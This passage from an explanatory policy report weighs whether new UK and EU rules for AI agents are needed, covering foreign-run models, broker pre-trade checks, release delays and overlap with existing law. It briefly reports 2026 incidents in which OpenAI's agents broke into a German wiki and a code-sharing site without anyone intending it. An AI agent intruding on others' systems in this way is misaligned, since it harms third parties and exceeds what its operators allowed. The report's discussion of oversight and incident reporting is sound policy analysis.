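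A shutdown order to a British data centre would not stop a model running abroad. But rules on brokers, banks and other services apply to any agent that uses them, regardless of who made its model. A pre-trade check rejects an oversized order from a downloaded Chinese model just as it would one from ChatGPT. An agent that attacks computers over the open internet passes through no equivalent checkpoint, so the objection about models running abroad is much stronger there. The committee wants the UK to pursue a global convention on AI safety in 2027 and has asked for evidence on it.

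Strict national rules could also deter foreign developers from releasing models in a country. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith sees this as evidence that regulation slows access to models that Britain needs, including for cybersecurity. But the UK had no law specifically on frontier AI, so such a law can't explain its 7%. The EU's higher figure is consistent with stricter rules causing some delayed or withheld releases, but the difference is only four percentage points and could have other causes.

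#### New rules may duplicate existing law

In February, the UK government told the Lords that data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules already applied to AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU has more overlapping rules. *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the AI Act and four other EU frameworks that may apply to an agent, depending on what it does and where. A company might have to send similar reports about one incident to several regulators by different deadlines.

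Technology-neutral rules also have advantages. The US market access rule covers language models without mentioning them, and a new rule for AI traders could just duplicate its limits on order size.

However, the 2026 break-ins exposed gaps in existing law. Criminal law is hard to apply when nobody intended an intrusion, and OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report its agents' attacks on a German wiki and a code-sharing site. A rule requiring developers to report such incidents would duplicate few existing requirements. By October, the UK government had itself decided to seek new powers, and Breeden doubted whether technology-neutral rules would remain sufficient, because they were not written with autonomous agents in mind. Governments can limit the remaining duplication by accepting one report for several purposes. Under the UK bill, for example, the same notification would go to both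 the regulator and the NCSC.
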